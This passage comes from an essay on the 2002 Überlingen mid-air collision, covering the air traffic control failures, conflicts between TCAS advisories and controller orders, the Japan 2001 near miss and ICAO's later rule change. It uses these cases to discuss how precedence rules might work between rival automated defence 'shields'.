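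The technicians also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres at 21:23. The backup telephone system had a fault, and the controller lost time trying to call Friedrichshafen about the Airbus. He didn't know there was a mobile phone at the supervisor's desk. Two qualified staff members were in the room to help with the technical work, and the controller thought they were technicians.

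Across the border, controllers at Karlsruhe had a working conflict alert, which went off at 21:33:24. Their supervisor was informed, and from 21:33:36 they tried eleven times to call Zurich, also using the priority button. At first they heard an engaged tone. The direct lines came back at 21:34:37, and some of the last calls rang in Zurich, but by then the Zurich controller was dealing with the two aircraft and probably didn't know the telephones were working again.

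Karlsruhe's overlap with Zurich allowed its controllers to detect the danger, and they could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but they weren't allowed to intervene in Zurich's area without first coordinating with Zurich. The BFU defends their decision not to broadcast, arguing that a warning would have confused everybody and that the crews may not have been listening to that frequency. That seems right for the last half-minute, when another voice might have added a third set of orders. It is less obviously right for 21:33:40, when nobody had given either crew an order and there was still time to turn one of the aircraft.

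The audible alert in Zurich sounded only once, at 21:35:00, and nobody in the room heard it. By then it could have given the controller little new information. The radio report of the Boeing's descent might have helped more, but its first words were garbled because both pilots spoke at once, and the Airbus crew called on the other frequency during the rest. The controller had noted that the Tupolev was descending, considered the problem solved and turned to the Airbus.

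The aircraft were less well protected than the number of safeguards suggests, because a single maintenance job disabled both the visual alert and the main telephone lines, a common-mode failure. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), which the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol commissioned, gives this more weight than BFU does. Johnson points out that BFU's recommendations on maintenance do not explicitly include a risk assessment beforehand. The Swiss organisation had also missed chances to learn from two earlier near misses that had similarities to the events before the collision.

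### Two safe plans that made a collision

The controller's order would probably have worked without TCAS. The Tupolev had descended to 34,890 feet when the paths crossed, and would have been about 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. The TCAS advisories would also have worked without the controller, as Eurocontrol confirmed in simulations. If each crew had taken eight seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft would have each moved about 700 feet vertically, in opposite directions, by the time their paths crossed.

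| | The Boeing stays level | The Boeing descends |
|---|---|---|
| **The Tupolev descends** | about 1,100 feet apart | collision |
| **The Tupolev climbs** | about 700 feet apart | about 1,400 feet apart |

The controller was aiming for the top left cell and TCAS for the bottom right. Each crew carried out half of a good plan.

The two TCAS units gave compatible advisories throughout. The contradictory instruction came from the controller, who couldn't see the advisories. The units had no input for the controller's instructions, so they would have received the same data if the Tupolev's crew had disobeyed their advisory for no reason.

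This could easily happen even to shields that coordinate well, because connecting them to each other doesn't protect them from outside orders. Suppose A's and B's shields agree by radio to send A's interceptors above the swarm and B's below it. A harbour official who doesn't know about the agreement sees the fleets converging and orders A's interceptors to fly lower. The order and the agreement would each be safe alone, but together they could send A's interceptors down into B's path.

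### Rules that did not settle the question

Several organisations had tried to settle in advance which order a crew in the Tupolev's position should follow, but their texts didn't agree. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets worldwide standards, warned pilots not to manoeuvre against an advisory, but it put the warning in a volume of mainly technical specifications. Its procedures for pilots described the advisories as assistance and left the captain's "best judgement and full authority" intact. They didn't cover disagreements between a controller and TCAS.

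ICAO told controllers to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. That rule gives no protection until the report reaches the controller, and no such report reached the controller over Überlingen.

The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which could suggest that the controller comes first, but it also required pilots to follow an advisory. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also described correct execution of the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding collisions. A crew couldn't follow both parts of the manual when the controller ordered "descend" and TCAS called "climb".

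A rule about which command takes priority works only if everyone who may have to give way has accepted it. A 1998 leaflet from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities clearly advised pilots to follow the TCAS advisory if it conflicted with a simultaneous instruction from a controller. But neither Russia nor Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, belonged to that body, so the leaflet had no legal force for either crew.

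Neither crew had practised responding to a controller whose order contradicted TCAS. The Tupolev's pilots had studied TCAS in the classroom but had never practised with it in a simulator. The Boeing's pilots had practised with it in a simulator, but their exercises didn't include such an order.

### Why TCAS did not change its mind

The version of TCAS in both aircraft could reverse an advisory, so that the Boeing would climb and the Tupolev descend. That would have fitted what the Tupolev was already doing. But a reversal had to meet four conditions:

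- At least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory.
- At least four seconds remained before the predicted collision.
- The new directions would leave a larger gap than the old ones, and one of more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

The last condition prevented a reversal over Überlingen. Both aircraft descended at similar rates and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so neither was clearly above the other. The designers had set strict conditions because frequent reversals would have made pilots trust TCAS less. These conditions reduced needless reversals but also ruled out this necessary one.

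As the danger continued, the units strengthened their original advisories. They didn't coordinate the timing, so the Boeing's "increase descent" came 14 seconds before the Tupolev's "increase climb". The Boeing's pilots obeyed, and their steeper descent reduced the height difference between the aircraft. A response that assumes the other party is cooperating can make things worse when the other party isn't.

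Engineers had developed a better reversal rule before the accident. In Eurocontrol's simulation, this rule produced a reversal early enough for the aircraft to pass safely, provided the Boeing's crew followed the reversed command.

### Two aircraft from the same airline

A very similar conflict had nearly caused a far larger disaster in Japan on 31 January 2001. A Japan Airlines DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet, and a trainee controller had cleared a Boeing 747 of the same airline to climb through that height on a crossing path. The trainee noticed the danger and meant to send one aircraft down, but instructed the wrong one, as Fullbrook (2002) and Aviation Safety Network describe. The 747's crew received an order to descend to 35,000 feet and, at the same time, a TCAS advisory to climb. They descended, and the DC-10's crew also descended, following their own TCAS advisory.

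Jeziorski reports the airline's statement that the 747's captain saw the DC-10 from 74 kilometres away, in daylight and excellent visibility. Seeing it may have made matters worse, because the captain judged by eye that descending would avoid the DC-10 and assumed that the controller had considered both aircraft. At the last moment the DC-10's pilots pulled up and the 747's crew dived more steeply. According to SKYbrary's *ACAS II Bulletin* (2022), the two aircraft, carrying 677 people in total, missed each other by about 130 feet. Fullbrook puts the distance at ten metres. The sudden manoeuvres injured 100 people on the 747. If its crew had climbed as TCAS advised, the 747 would have been at about 37,800 feet when it passed the descending DC-10.

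The Japanese case makes it harder to blame Überlingen on one airline's manuals or on differences between Russian and Western training. Both crews worked for the same company, yet one followed air traffic control and the other followed its collision-avoidance system. They avoided a collision because they could see each other in daylight, whereas the Überlingen crews were flying at night.

Investigators had identified the problem a year before Überlingen. The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) says that an interim report in June 2001 attributed the near collision to confused communications and manoeuvres that contradicted the warning system, and recommended a study of how pilots react to such warnings. Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan* suggests that Japan asked ICAO for a clear rule before Überlingen, but Fullbrook, writing shortly after the collision, reports that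 the investigators were about to make that request. ICAO had not settled the matter when the aircraft collided on 1 July 2002.

### Who comes first now

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller told them. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow an advisory "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, according to SKYbrary. The main exception is when following the advisory would clearly endanger the aircraft.

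There are good reasons for TCAS to take precedence over the controller in the last half-minute before a possible collision. It updates its calculations every second, while the controller's radar picture in Zurich updated every twelve seconds. It also gives coordinated commands to both aircraft at once, whereas a controller has to speak to one crew at a time. The BFU adds that a pilot has no better basis for a decision than TCAS. These advantages don't make TCAS better at managing traffic an hour ahead, so it takes precedence only once it issues an advisory.

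The ranking also has to cover other warnings. The Tupolev's manual put warnings about hitting the ground above TCAS. If ten systems and officials can give commands, 45 pairs of them could disagree, but a single list ranking them from first to tenth would settle every disagreement. Rules written one pair at a time are more likely to leave gaps or contradict one another.

TCAS has also changed. Version 7.1, now mandatory in Europe, can reverse its advisories in situations like the one in Japan, where the version then in use could not. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, replaces many of the hand-written conditions with tables computed in advance from a model of how encounters may develop. It can coordinate with older TCAS units. Shields could likewise use different methods to detect and classify threats, as long as they shared the part that coordinates their movements.

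BFU also recommended that aircraft send their advisories to controllers automatically, and some control centres have since adopted this. In Zurich, such a message might have arrived just in time. The radar picture changed at 21:35:12 and 21:35:24, so the previous update was probably at 21:35:00, four seconds after the advisories and three seconds before the controller repeated the order to descend. If the controller had noticed "climb" beside the Tupolev in those three seconds, he might not have repeated the order. Without such a message, the first radar image that clearly showed the Boeing descending appeared eight seconds before the collision.

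People under stress also have to obey the rule. In 2022 Eurocontrol, which wrote the bulletin on SKYbrary, still felt the need to remind pilots to follow every advisory "promptly and accurately", even when they believe they can see the other aircraft. If 90% of crews did so, both crews would comply in 81% of encounters. The other 19% would not all be dangerous, because one crew's manoeuvre may be enough if the other stays level. The worst case is a crew flying in the opposite direction to its advisory, as the Tupolev's and the 747's did. Some newer Airbus aircraft reduce this risk with an autopilot that can fly the advisory.

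### Whether rivals would give way

Everyone involved in the Überlingen collision wanted the aircraft to miss each other. The Tupolev's crew had nothing to gain by descending once the Boeing was descending, and they would surely have climbed if they had known it was. This shared aim makes a precedence rule easy to accept. Hostile governments let their airliners follow the same rule because neither cares which aircraft climbs.

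Shield controllers might care a great deal about who gives way. If A's interceptors must leave the space above the port whenever B's arrive, B gains control of the port. A tie-break by identification number would favour the same shield every time. The controllers could alternate priority or draw lots each month, but A's controllers might still suspect that B's were about to exploit their turn.

Rivals have accepted precedence rules where collisions endangered both. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would observe the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, which include rules on which ship must give way. The agreement is widely credited with reducing dangerous encounters, but it worked better against accidents than against deliberate collisions. In 1988 Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea during a dispute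 over the right to sail there.

The improved reversal rule would also work badly between rivals. It makes the cooperative aircraft adapt to the one that disobeys, which is sensible if the disobedience is a mistake. But if B's controller knew that A's interceptors would always adapt, B could ignore its own commands and always fly the path it preferred. A might therefore refuse to adapt, which would put the fleets back on a collision course.

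A's shield would also need a rule for classifying departures from an agreed signal. TCAS can't mistake an airliner that disobeys its instructions for an attacker, because it has no category for attackers and no weapons, but a shield has both. If B's interceptors descended after the agreed signal to climb, a harbour official might have ordered the descent, but A's rule could easily classify it as the start of an attack.

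Precedence also makes the top-ranked system a better target. Someone who captured it or fed it false data could move the other fleets. Pilots near Washington responded to aircraft that didn't exist because they had correctly learned to obey collision warnings.

The limits on what the winner of a dispute can demand therefore matter at least as much as who wins. With the losses from the first-strike example, 10 for a clash and 100 for letting an attacker through, A does better to give way only if it thinks the chance that someone has captured B is below 10%. If the rule required only that A's interceptors move a few hundred metres aside and keep their weapons, the loss from giving way to a captured B might be 20. A could then accept the rule even if it put the chance of capture at 40%. TCAS has similar limits, since it can instruct a crew to climb or descend but does not control where they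 are going.
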